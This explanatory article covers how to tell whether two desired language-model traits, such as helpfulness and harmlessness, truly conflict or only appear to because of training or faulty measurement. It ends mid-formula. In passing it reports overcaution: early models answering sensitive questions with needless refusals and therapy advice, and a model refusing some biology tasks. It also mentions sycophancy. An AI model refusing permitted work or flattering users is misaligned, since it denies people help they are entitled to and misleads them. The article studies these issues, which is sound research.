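# How to tell whether two desired model traits truly conflict or only appear to because of training

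## What a trade-off between two model traits is, and what can cause one

A trade-off between two traits of a language model exists when raising one lowers the other. A trait here is any measurable property that developers want in a model, such as accuracy, harmlessness, warmth or calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right). Training a model to improve one trait often weakens another. This loss may be unavoidable however the model is trained, or it may come from the developers' choice of data or method and be avoidable with a different choice. Comparing scores before and after training does not show whether the loss was avoidable.

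The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released that year. After learning to predict text, the largest models went through four more stages of training. The first two taught them to reason at length before answering. During the second, the flagship model's score on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The last two stages added the ability to answer directly and broadened the range of tasks. Scores on AIME'24 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, then fell, even though the team had used the second-stage model to generate the third stage's reasoning examples in order to preserve its abilities. The team guessed that the broader training had weakened some specialised skill, and it accepted the loss in return for versatility.

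In July 2025 Alibaba gave up the combined design and announced that it would train the direct-answer model and the reasoning model separately "to achieve the best possible quality", according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. Qwen's page for the later reasoning model confirms that it works only in reasoning mode. Training two models avoided the problem, but it didn't show whether one model of that size could have kept its mathematical ability while gaining the versatility, with a different mix of data or order of training stages.

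### Stages of training

In pretraining, by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. In preference training, people or another model judge which of two responses is better, and the training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, each response receives a reward, and the training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences.

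Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined these steps at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Combining a reward model with RL is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The recipe is everything the developer chooses: the data, the objective, the algorithm, the settings and the order of stages.

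### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

Comparing models on two traits at once calls for a notion that the economist Vilfredo Pareto lent his name to. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on both traits and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models, among those under consideration, that no other model in the group dominates. Take four invented models of the same size, with scores out of 100:

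| Model | Accuracy | Harmlessness | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 60 | Yes |
| B | 76 | 78 | Yes |
| C | 70 | 74 | No: B dominates it |
| D | 62 | 90 | Yes |

Along the front from A to B to D, accuracy falls as harmlessness rises. This is an attained front, the Pareto front of the models that someone has trained, and it can lie well short of what is possible. Suppose another team changes the recipe and trains a model E that scores 85 and 91. E dominates all four earlier models, so the front now consists of E alone. A developer who had only the first four might have concluded that the traits conflict.

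### A claim that evidence can refute

The claim that two traits conflict is testable when it specifies a model size and target scores, for example that no model of size N scores at least *a* on the first trait and at least *b* on the second. The trade-off is intrinsic if no training recipe can produce a model of that size that meets both targets, given how the traits are defined. A training artifact is a loss in one trait that a different recipe would have avoided without sacrificing the other.

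The claim covers every model of size N that anyone could train, so one model that meets both targets refutes it. With *a* and *b* both at 75, model B refutes it. With both at 80, none of the four models in the table refutes it, but model E does. A failed attempt to meet both targets is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the next recipe may succeed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry between ordinary AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, and safety research, which has to give evidence that a behaviour is absent. The paper follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating claims of absence as conjectures that must survive severe tests. A claim of conflict is also a claim of absence, so it gains support only to the extent that people have tried hard to refute it and failed.

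How much a run of failures should count depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed. Let *p* be the initial probability that a model meeting both targets exists, and *s* the chance that a single attempt would find one if it did. After *k* independent failures, the probability that such a model exists is

*p*(1 − *s*)^*k* / [*p*(1 − *s*)^*k* + 1 − *p*].

If we start with a 50% probability that two traits are compatible, and each training attempt has a one in ten chance of achieving both if they are, ten failures lower that probability to about 26%. If the chance per attempt is one in a hundred, ten failures lower it only to about 47%. These figures also assume independent attempts, which are rare in practice. Ten runs of one recipe with slightly different settings share any flaw in that recipe, so as evidence they are closer to one attempt than to ten.

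InstructGPT had an apparent trade-off that turned out to be mostly a training artifact. During RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall below GPT-3's on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. When they mixed the RL updates with updates that trained the model to predict its original pretraining text, the losses shrank greatly, and human raters liked the responses as much as before. Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, later wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that this change had mostly but not entirely removed the regressions. It is still unclear whether the remaining loss was intrinsic, since nobody had shown that it was and this method had not removed it.

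Only a single model that meets both targets, at the stated size and on sound tests, refutes the claim that two traits conflict. Alibaba's two separate Qwen models don't refute it, however good each is at its own job.

The target levels matter as much as the size. Unless they are specified, "safety conflicts with reasoning" can be true or false depending on which levels the speaker means. If both targets are 100, almost any two traits conflict, because hardly any model is perfect at anything. A mediocre model is enough to refute the claim if both targets are 50. A model that meets one pair of targets also meets every lower pair, and if no model can meet a pair, none can meet a higher one. Two researchers who seem to disagree may therefore be talking about different target levels.

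An artifact can also occur when there is an intrinsic trade-off at higher scores. Suppose models of a certain size can reach 88 on both traits, but none can reach 90 on both, so the trade-off at 90 is intrinsic. That limit does not explain why a developer's model lost 8 points of accuracy in moving from A's scores to B's, because a possible model at 88 and 88 dominates both A and B.

### Six possible causes

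An observed loss can have at least six causes, and several can act at once. The table lists each cause with the change that would remove it.

| Cause | How the loss arises | Change that would remove it | Status of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting definitions | The two traits, as defined, require different responses to the same request | Redefine one of the traits | Intrinsic under those definitions |
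| Statistical limit | The input lacks the information needed to satisfy both traits | Add the information to the input | Intrinsic while the input stays as it is |
| Too small a model | The network lacks the capacity to do both things well | Use a larger or differently shaped network | Intrinsic at that size |
| Correlated training data | In the data, the wanted trait comes along with something unwanted | Collect or select data that separate them | Artifact |
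| Side effects of the method | The training procedure alters more than its target | Change the objective, the algorithm or the order of stages | Artifact |
| Faulty scoring | The test reacts to something other than the trait | Repair the test and score the same models again | No real loss, or one of a different size |

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard example of two traits whose definitions conflict. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and noted that helpfulness to a user clearly conflicts with harmlessness to others when the user wants help with something harmful. If helpfulness means doing whatever the user asks, no training can make a model both helpful and harmless when a user requests bomb-making instructions. The paper defines helpfulness more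 narrowly, as attempting the task "as long as this isn't harmful", so refusing the bomb request doesn't make the model less helpful. This definition removes the conflict without changing the model, but the conflict returns if a test counts every refusal as unhelpful.

A statistical limit arises when two situations call for different behaviour but look identical to the model. Suppose that some users who ask an AI agent to delete an account have the authority to do so and others do not, and that nothing in the input tells them apart. If the agent deletes the account with probability *p* each time, it serves a share *p* of the authorised users and correctly refuses a share 1 − *p* of the unauthorised ones. The two shares always add up to 1, so no model can exceed 0.5 on both, however large it is or however it is trained. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes a general argument of this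 kind: where the user's intent and authority are missing from the input, training on inputs and outputs can teach only a surface correlate of safe action. Both arguments depend on that information being missing. Partial clues in the input loosen the limit, and a record of each user's permissions would remove it in the deletion example.

Capacity is harder to establish as a cause, because developers seldom change only a model's size. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares generations of Qwen models and attributes the loss it studies to a capacity constraint, which wider networks and better training data relieve. On the paper's coupling index, where a higher value goes with a smaller loss, Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.619 and the later Qwen3-8B scores 0.741. The paper credits the improvement to better-chosen data, but says it cannot fully separate the data's effect from that of other changes to the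 recipe between the generations. Because the two models are nearly the same size but score quite differently, size alone cannot account for the older model's result, although a poor training recipe may well do more harm to a small network.

Correlations in the training data can cause unintended losses. Ouyang and colleagues mention earlier work in which efforts to make models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because of prejudicial correlations in the training data between toxicity and those groups. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a case from their own work at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many of their early models answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.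 The team traced this partly to its data collection. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, they picked the *more harmful* of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. The data therefore contained many examples of conduct to avoid but almost none of thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and a flat refusal was the easiest way to score well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts eased the problem. For future work, the team proposed having crowdworkers choose the best available response instead.

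A training method can have side effects even when the data is well chosen. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the loss of general ability as a consequence of training in sequence, where a later safety stage disrupts what earlier stages built, and proposes constraining the later updates to reduce the disruption. Another side effect comes from the training objective. RL for language models commonly includes a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities are from those of its starting model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites research showing that this set-up can specify only targets with a single peak, so the variety of a model's answers collapses even when the training works as designed. That loss may be unavoidable with this method, but it would be an intrinsic trade-off only if every other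 method also led to it.

*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) provides direct evidence that side effects vary with the recipe. The study used four language models and 29,568 samples, each of which pairs a scenario and a value with an action. It applied several interventions to strengthen a chosen value and measured how the other values changed. Interventions with similar gains on the chosen value shifted the others in markedly different patterns, although some values did tend to move together.

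An apparent trade-off may be only a result of faulty scoring. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt meant to elicit good behaviour slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but changing the test's formatting affected the scores much more. Bai and colleagues measured gender bias through sentences such as "The CEO was a". After RLHF, their models were less than a tenth as likely to complete such a sentence with a gendered word, so the results were mostly noise. When they reworded the test into a form more familiar to the models, the models' biases closely tracked those of the underlying language model.

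*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that several headline gaps between reasoning models narrow once the evaluator holds constant the number of samples per question, the prompt template and the dataset version. Many published comparisons also don't check whether a difference could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In the other 84%, a difference of a point or two could reflect either a trade-off or chance.

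### The "alignment tax"

Much of the discussion of trade-offs in language models uses the term "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces the first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used the term for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. The EA Forum's entry on the term lists the two responses he distinguished, which are getting developers to accept the tax and reducing it through technical work.

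People at first expected a positive tax, and they had whole projects in mind more than test scores. On the Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time* page, Yudkowsky compares a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI with one that cuts every corner, and argues that the careful one would by default need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He argues mostly by analogy with space probes, secure operating systems and other engineering in which a single failure has severe consequences. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry also defines the tax broadly, counting extra developer time and computing power along with lost performance. It describes two extremes, "No Tax", where an aligned system loses no performance, and "Max Tax", where it loses all of it, and puts the likely outcome somewhere between them.

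Leike's essay separates three kinds of alignment tax: the performance tax, the cost of development, and the delay before a model's release. Training experiments provide evidence about the performance tax. In this narrower sense, an alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers train it to behave as intended. The same loss is called a "safety tax" when the training is for safety.

An alignment tax can be negative. Askell and colleagues wrote of "alignment taxes/bonuses" in 2021, and Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF lowered the scores of their small models but raised or preserved those of their two largest. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post of September 2024, made a broader argument from such results. RLHF began as an alignment technique and made models less toxic, and every major laboratory adopted it because it also made them more useful. The post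 argues that some alignment techniques shift the whole trade-off curve, making a model both safer and more capable than it would be without them. It accepts that developers would still have to trade safety against capability along the new curve.

Readers of the post objected that it used the term too broadly. One argued that capabilities would probably rise further if the raters in RLHF rewarded helpfulness alone and ignored harm, so training for harmlessness still holds capabilities back. Another pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while a safe advanced system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The first objection depends on the baseline. RLHF looks like a large gain over a raw pretrained model, which only continues text. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a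 model more than a hundred times its size. The tax could still be positive when the baseline is a model with the same training for helpfulness and none for harmlessness, and the popularity of RLHF does not show whether it is. The sign of the tax also depends on the trait, since the training that made raters prefer InstructGPT lowered its reading-comprehension scores until the team changed the training method.

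Recent work still finds small positive taxes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how well the model behaves later. The treated models behaved better, but their average score across seven general benchmarks was 2 to 4 percentage points lower. Scores for factual knowledge and instruction following hardly changed, while some reasoning scores fell. *Alignment Pretraining* calls the tax minimal and leaves it to later work to find data mixes that make it consistently negligible.

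## Measuring what one trait costs another

The usual measure of an alignment tax is a subtraction:

*tax* = *score before training* − *score after training*.

A positive result means that the model lost ability. The formula leaves open which model counts as "before". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety-trained model scores 63 on a reasoning test. Its tax depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Tax | What the difference includes |
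|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 55 | −8 | All training since pretraining, including the training to follow instructions |
| Instruction-tuned model | 68 | 5 | The whole safety stage, including any effect of simply training for longer |
| Matched control | 66 | 3 | Only the safety content of the last stage |

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the pretrained model as the baseline in its formula, but its experiments measure changes from Llama and Qwen models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. A matched control is the starting model after the same amount of similar training without the content under test.

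Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and trained a control on the same questions with correct answers. The model trained on harmful answers refused 62.3% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 87.1% for the original model and 78.6% for the control. That is a drop of 24.8 points from the original model and 16.3 from the control. Training on correct answers seems to account for about a third of the 24.8-point drop, but the test had only 35 requests, so the 8.5-point gap between the original model and the control could be chance.

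A developer deciding whether to add a safety stage should compare the resulting model with the one it would otherwise release. Finding out whether the safety content caused the loss requires the matched control.

Companies seldom release the version of a model from just before its safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) built a substitute by removing a single "refusal direction" from the weights of released models, which disables most refusals and leaves most other abilities intact. An AI judge compared answers from the original and altered versions, and the "safety cost" was the share of comparisons in which it found the altered version more helpful. If the removal also damages the model in other ways, the safety-trained version looks better by comparison and the measured safety cost is too low. The team therefore tested the altered models on ordinary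 tasks and repeated the safety training from scratch on matched checkpoints.

### Comparing methods at an equal gain

A training method that hardly improves a model's safety will usually do little harm to its capabilities. For example, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for safety with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It also tested four variants meant to preserve general ability: averaging model weights (merging), mixing in general data, training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and removing the part of each update that would interfere with general tasks (gradient projection). The table gives scores for resisting harmful prompts (StrongREJECT), following instructions (IFEval) and knowledge (MMLU).

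| Model | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO with merging | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| DPO with general data | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| DPO with gradient projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Plain DPO lost 26 points on IFEval, and the version with general data lost fewer than 3. But general data also reduced the gain on StrongREJECT from 41 points to less than 1, so the smaller loss is little evidence of how much IFEval performance a model would lose if this method made it safe. LoRA and gradient projection are easier to compare, because their StrongREJECT scores are within 1.5 points of each other. LoRA lost 8.3 points on IFEval and gradient projection lost 3.5. The match in safety is still imperfect, since LoRA scored 43.8 on WildChat, another of the safety tests, and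 gradient projection scored 38.4.

Averaging gains and losses across traits into one number can mislead. The same paper reports an "average gain" of 20.19% for supervised fine-tuning on Llama. That figure is the mean of the relative changes on ten tests, and the gain comes entirely from WildChat, where the score rose 216%, from 15.8 to 50.0. The other nine changes add up to slightly less than zero. The paper recommends reading the average alongside the individual scores.

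A better procedure is to train models with each method at several strengths and compare how much of one trait is lost at the same level of the gained trait. Ranking the methods on each trait separately doesn't show which has the smaller loss for the same gain. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared four preference-training methods and found that DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, while PPO and DPO did best on safety. KTO's lead over PPO in accuracy could mean that it loses less accuracy for the same gain in safety, or only that it added less safety.

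Yoon and colleagues ran into the same problem when comparing languages. Qwen3 had a low safety cost in some languages other than English because its safety training had little effect in them, leaving the model more willing to produce harmful answers. Chinese allowed a fairer comparison because safety training improved safety almost as much as in English. The safety cost in Chinese was still higher than in English for most of the models.

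Matching models on safety also requires an agreed measure of safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that papers define "safety level" differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that capability tests with the same label tend to rank models in similar orders, while safety tests with the same label do not. Two models that match on one safety test may score very differently on another, so a careful comparison reports results from several tests.

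### Sampling error and paired answers

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited set of questions. Its standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the score that the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. If two models answer separate samples of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.05 points. A drop from 70% to 68% is then about one standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

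The same drop is stronger evidence if both models answered the same questions, because the questions on which their results agree cancel out. Suppose that the results differ on 10% of the 1,000 questions, with the trained model losing 60 answers that the original got right and gaining 40 that it got wrong. Where *d* is the share of questions with different results and Δ is the difference in accuracy, the standard error becomes

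√((*d* − Δ²)/*n*) = √((0.10 − 0.02²)/1000) ≈ 1.0 point.

The 2-point drop is now about two standard errors, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this paired analysis because it gives more precision from the same data. It requires the result on each question, but many reports publish only totals.

Standard errors need a further correction when test questions are related. DROP, one of the reading tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell, asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage may get several wrong. When Miller accounted for this with Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

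Before running a test, an investigator can calculate the smallest loss it is likely to detect. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. In the paired example above, that is 2.8 points, and the test would miss a true loss of 2 points about half the time. Detecting a 2-point loss 80% of the time would take about 2,000 paired questions, or more than 8,000 per model without pairing.

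Sampling more answers per question also helps, because a language model's answers vary between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many answers to each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

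### Training seeds and the meaning of "no drop"

These standard errors describe particular trained models. A claim about a recipe also has to allow for the training seed, the random starting point that determines such things as the order of the training examples. Two runs of one recipe with different seeds produce different models. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of τ, and an investigator trains *r* models with each of two recipes, the standard error of the difference between the recipes is roughly

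√(*SE*² + 2τ²/*r*),

where *SE* is the error from the test itself. With *SE* and τ both at 1 point and one run per recipe, the total is 1.7 points, and the paired 2-point drop shrinks from two standard errors to 1.2. With five runs per recipe, the total falls to 1.2 points or less. More test questions cannot replace the extra runs, since they leave τ unchanged.

Kaplan repeated some of the fine-tunes with new seeds and tested whether each model turned down power and resources that its task didn't require. When all the medical advice was harmful, the score fell by 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 with the other. When three-quarters of it was harmful, the score fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points. The seed mattered little in these cases, but two runs are too few to estimate τ well. The unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so it is safest to retest the baseline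 alongside the new model.

A small or noisy test can miss real losses, so a nonsignificant difference is not evidence that a trait survived intact. To claim "no drop", the investigator has to state an equivalence margin, the largest loss too small to matter, and show that the data rule out anything larger. The standard method is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. If a model's score drops by 0.5 points with a standard error of 1 point, the interval runs from a gain of 1.1 to a loss of 2.1. This rules out a loss of 3 points but not a loss of 2. The investigator should set the margin before seeing the results, to avoid picking one that the data happen to satisfy. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the interval, so readers can apply their own margin, and discloses that the study's reference margin of 5 points was not fixed before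 the measurements.

Testing many traits at once creates the opposite error, finding a difference where none exists. Kaplan sampled answers twice from each of 40 model configurations and compared the two sets. The true difference was always zero, yet 2 of the 40 comparisons on the power-and-resources test were significant, as expected with a 5% threshold. At that threshold, testing a new model on 20 unrelated benchmarks will produce one significant change on average, even if training altered nothing.

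### Why comparing released models misleads

Researchers can look for trade-offs without training anything, by correlating two traits across models that companies have already released. But a negative correlation can't reliably establish that the traits conflict, nor can a positive one reliably rule it out.

Differences in training compute can hide a conflict. Suppose that a model's scores on two traits are *C* + *E* and *C* − *E*, where *C* rises with compute and *E* reflects how far the developer favoured one trait over the other. At any fixed level of compute, a point gained on one trait costs a point on the other. If *C* and *E* are independent, the correlation across all models is

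(Var *C* − Var *E*)/(Var *C* + Var *E*).

When the variance from compute is four times the variance from emphasis, the correlation is +0.6, and the traits seem to support each other.

Increasing training compute moves many scores together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave several dozen models a set of capability tests and extracted the one component along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then correlated each model's score on this component, and separately its estimated training compute, with its scores on safety tests, where higher scores meant better behaviour.

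| Test | Behaviour | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

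Ren and colleagues report that pairs of capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and they use this figure as a yardstick. They conclude that safety tests that correlate about as strongly with capability, such as ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, measure little beyond general capability. They call presenting such capability gains as progress in safety "safetywashing". Because of these correlations, a large model can score better than a small one on both truthfulness and reasoning even if, at either size, training for one trait harms the other.

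Chat training probably doesn't fully explain the negative correlation for sycophancy, because base models, which have had no chat training, showed nearly the same correlation (−65.6%). The correlation is still only a pattern across existing models, and does not show that a capable model has to be sycophantic.

Adjusting for compute or capability helps only as far as the adjustment captures what the models share. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the main factor behind a set of benchmarks followed models' release dates, but adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance only from 74.5% to 59.6%.

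Selection can make two independent traits appear to conflict. Suppose each trait is equally likely to be high or low, independently of the other, so the four combinations are equally common. If developers never release a model that is low on both, each of the other three combinations makes up 1/3 of released models. Among these models, each trait is high with probability 2/3 and both are high with probability 1/3. The covariance is 1/3 − (2/3)² = −1/9 and each trait's variance is 2/9, so the correlation is −0.5. If each trait is high with probability *q* before selection, the correlation among released models is −(1 − *q*). When only a fifth of all models are high on each trait, it is −0.8.

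Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) gives the example of hospital patients, among whom two unrelated diseases can appear linked because either one may put a person in hospital. Leaderboards that list only the best models, and papers that test only popular ones, select models in a similar way.

A small sample of models can also suggest a trade-off that disappears in a larger one. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) at first saw a trade-off between two safety tests for AI agents. One measured how often a model recognised harmless records of agent behaviour as harmless, and the other measured how little of a harmful task it would carry out. The rank correlation was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They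 also found no association between three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks after adjusting for knowledge. However, with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger, and they say the result does not establish independence.

### Refusals and missed behaviour

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After safety training, it refuses 80 of them and gets 650 of the other 920 right. If refusals count as errors, its accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. If the evaluator drops the refused questions, its accuracy rises slightly, to 70.7%. The evaluator can explain the difference by checking how the original model did on the same two groups of questions. If it got 30 of the 80 refused questions right and 670 of the others, then 30 of the 50 lost answers come from refusals and 20 from getting fewer of the others right. A looser refusal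 policy might recover the 30, but the 20 would need another explanation.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals as errors so that models can't raise their accuracy by skipping hard questions. Another reason to count them is that dropping refused questions changes the mix of questions scored, because models don't refuse at random. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused some kinds of biology tasks, particularly work on pathogens, much more often than others.

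Some of the loss may come from outside the network. Anthropic (2026) released a single model in two configurations: Mythos 5, and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. When the safeguards detect a high-risk request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included these substitute answers, given on about 8% of its tasks, in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also shared their weights but differed by 5.1 points on the agent test Terminal-Bench. Because the weights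 are identical, that gap comes from the safeguards and cannot show that safety and ability conflict inside the model.

Scoring rules can also make an incapable or overcautious model look safe. Wang and colleagues note that AgentHarm, their test of harmful tasks, counts failed attempts as safe, so a model too weak to finish a task is scored as safe on it. On R-Judge, a test of whether models can identify unsafe behaviour, answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 on the main metric, higher than five of the 21 models tested. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that scoring agents only on whether they refuse or comply forces a trade-off, because each extra refusal raises apparent safety and lowers task completion. It proposes separate scores for whether the agent did what the user wanted, stayed within its authority and ignored instructions planted by others.

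A test can also miss a loss if it never calls for the affected behaviour. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary knowledge and mathematics questions rarely trigger a model's safety training, so they used harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. On two of their three sets, safety training hardly changed the refusal rate, yet an AI judge often preferred the altered model's answers, mainly because they were more practical and comprehensive. Counting refusals alone would have missed this difference. AI judges have their own weaknesses, including a possible preference for longer answers.

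The result also depends on how the test is run. With three-quarters of the medical advice harmful, Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen model scored only 1.2 points below the control on the power-and-resources test when it reasoned before answering, but the same model scored 30.4 points below the control with reasoning switched off.

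## Checking whether the same request calls for two different answers

When a loss persists under careful measurement, one possible cause is that the two traits, as people have defined and labelled them, may call for different responses to the same request. An investigator can check this before any preference training, using pairs of responses to the same request with labels marking which response is better on each trait. The preference-pair conflict rate is the share of pairs, excluding those that tie on either trait, in which the two labels mark different responses as better.

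*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of two responses to the question "How to become a serial killer". One follows the instruction more completely and is better organised, so it wins on helpfulness, while the other wins on harmlessness. Such conflicts are common in safety data. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favoured different responses in 53.8% of pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, where people scored responses to general requests on five qualities, the conflict rate was 11.9% for three of the qualities and 17.9% for all five. Adding traits tends to raise the rate, because a pair counts as conflicting if any two of its labels disagree.

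### Errors in the labels

Random labelling errors pull the conflict rate towards 50%. If *c* is the true rate and *e* is the probability that exactly one of a pair's two labels is wrong, the observed rate is

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*c*.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 62.4% of the time on which response was more helpful and 60.9% of the time on which was more harmless. If their errors are independent, about a quarter of the labels for each trait are wrong and *e* is about 0.38. A dataset with no real conflicts would then show a conflict rate of 38%, and one made up entirely of conflicts would show 62%. On these rough assumptions, the observed 53.8% corresponds to a true rate of about two-thirds.

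Shared errors can make the conflict rate too low. A rater who likes a response overall may score it highly on every trait, a bias called the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this bias in AI judges of essays, although none showed it more strongly than the more affected of two human raters. A very low conflict rate can therefore mean that the raters barely distinguished the traits. For comparison, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators of HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, preferred different responses in 24% of pairs when judging helpfulness alone. If the labels for two traits conflict in only 3% of pairs, their errors probably coincide.

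### Scoring the starting model's own answers

A second measure uses answers from the model that a developer plans to train, since the responses in a dataset may not resemble them. The investigator generates one answer to each of several hundred prompts, scores every answer on both traits and calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. A strong positive correlation means answers that do well on one trait tend to do well on the other. It can also arise because some prompts are harder than others and lead to poor answers on both traits. Comparing several answers to the same prompt would remove that effect.

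The result also depends on the scorer. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, to score answers from a model not yet trained for either trait. The reward models ranked pairs of answers in the same order only 26% of the time, and their scores had a rank correlation of about −0.65. But on one of the two datasets, the harmlessness model gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness model penalised the same refusals. Some of the apparent conflict on innocent questions may therefore have come from the first harmlessness model's mistakes.

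Conflict can also change during training. *GD²PO* (2026) tracked disagreement between rewards and found that it faded early for some models learning to use tools but persisted throughout training for helpfulness and safety.

### Testing the two measures on seven pairs of traits

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether the two measures predict what happens after training. They paired helpfulness with four other traits from HelpSteer and three from UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4. For verbosity, one of the HelpSteer traits, they trained some models towards longer answers and others towards shorter ones, which gave eight settings in all.

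They trained the models with multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), an extension of DPO in which a weight *w* sets the balance between two traits. At *w* = 1 only helpfulness counts. For each pair of responses, training lowers the loss −log σ(*z*), where σ is the logistic function and

*z* = [β*d* − (1 − *w*)*m*] / *w*.

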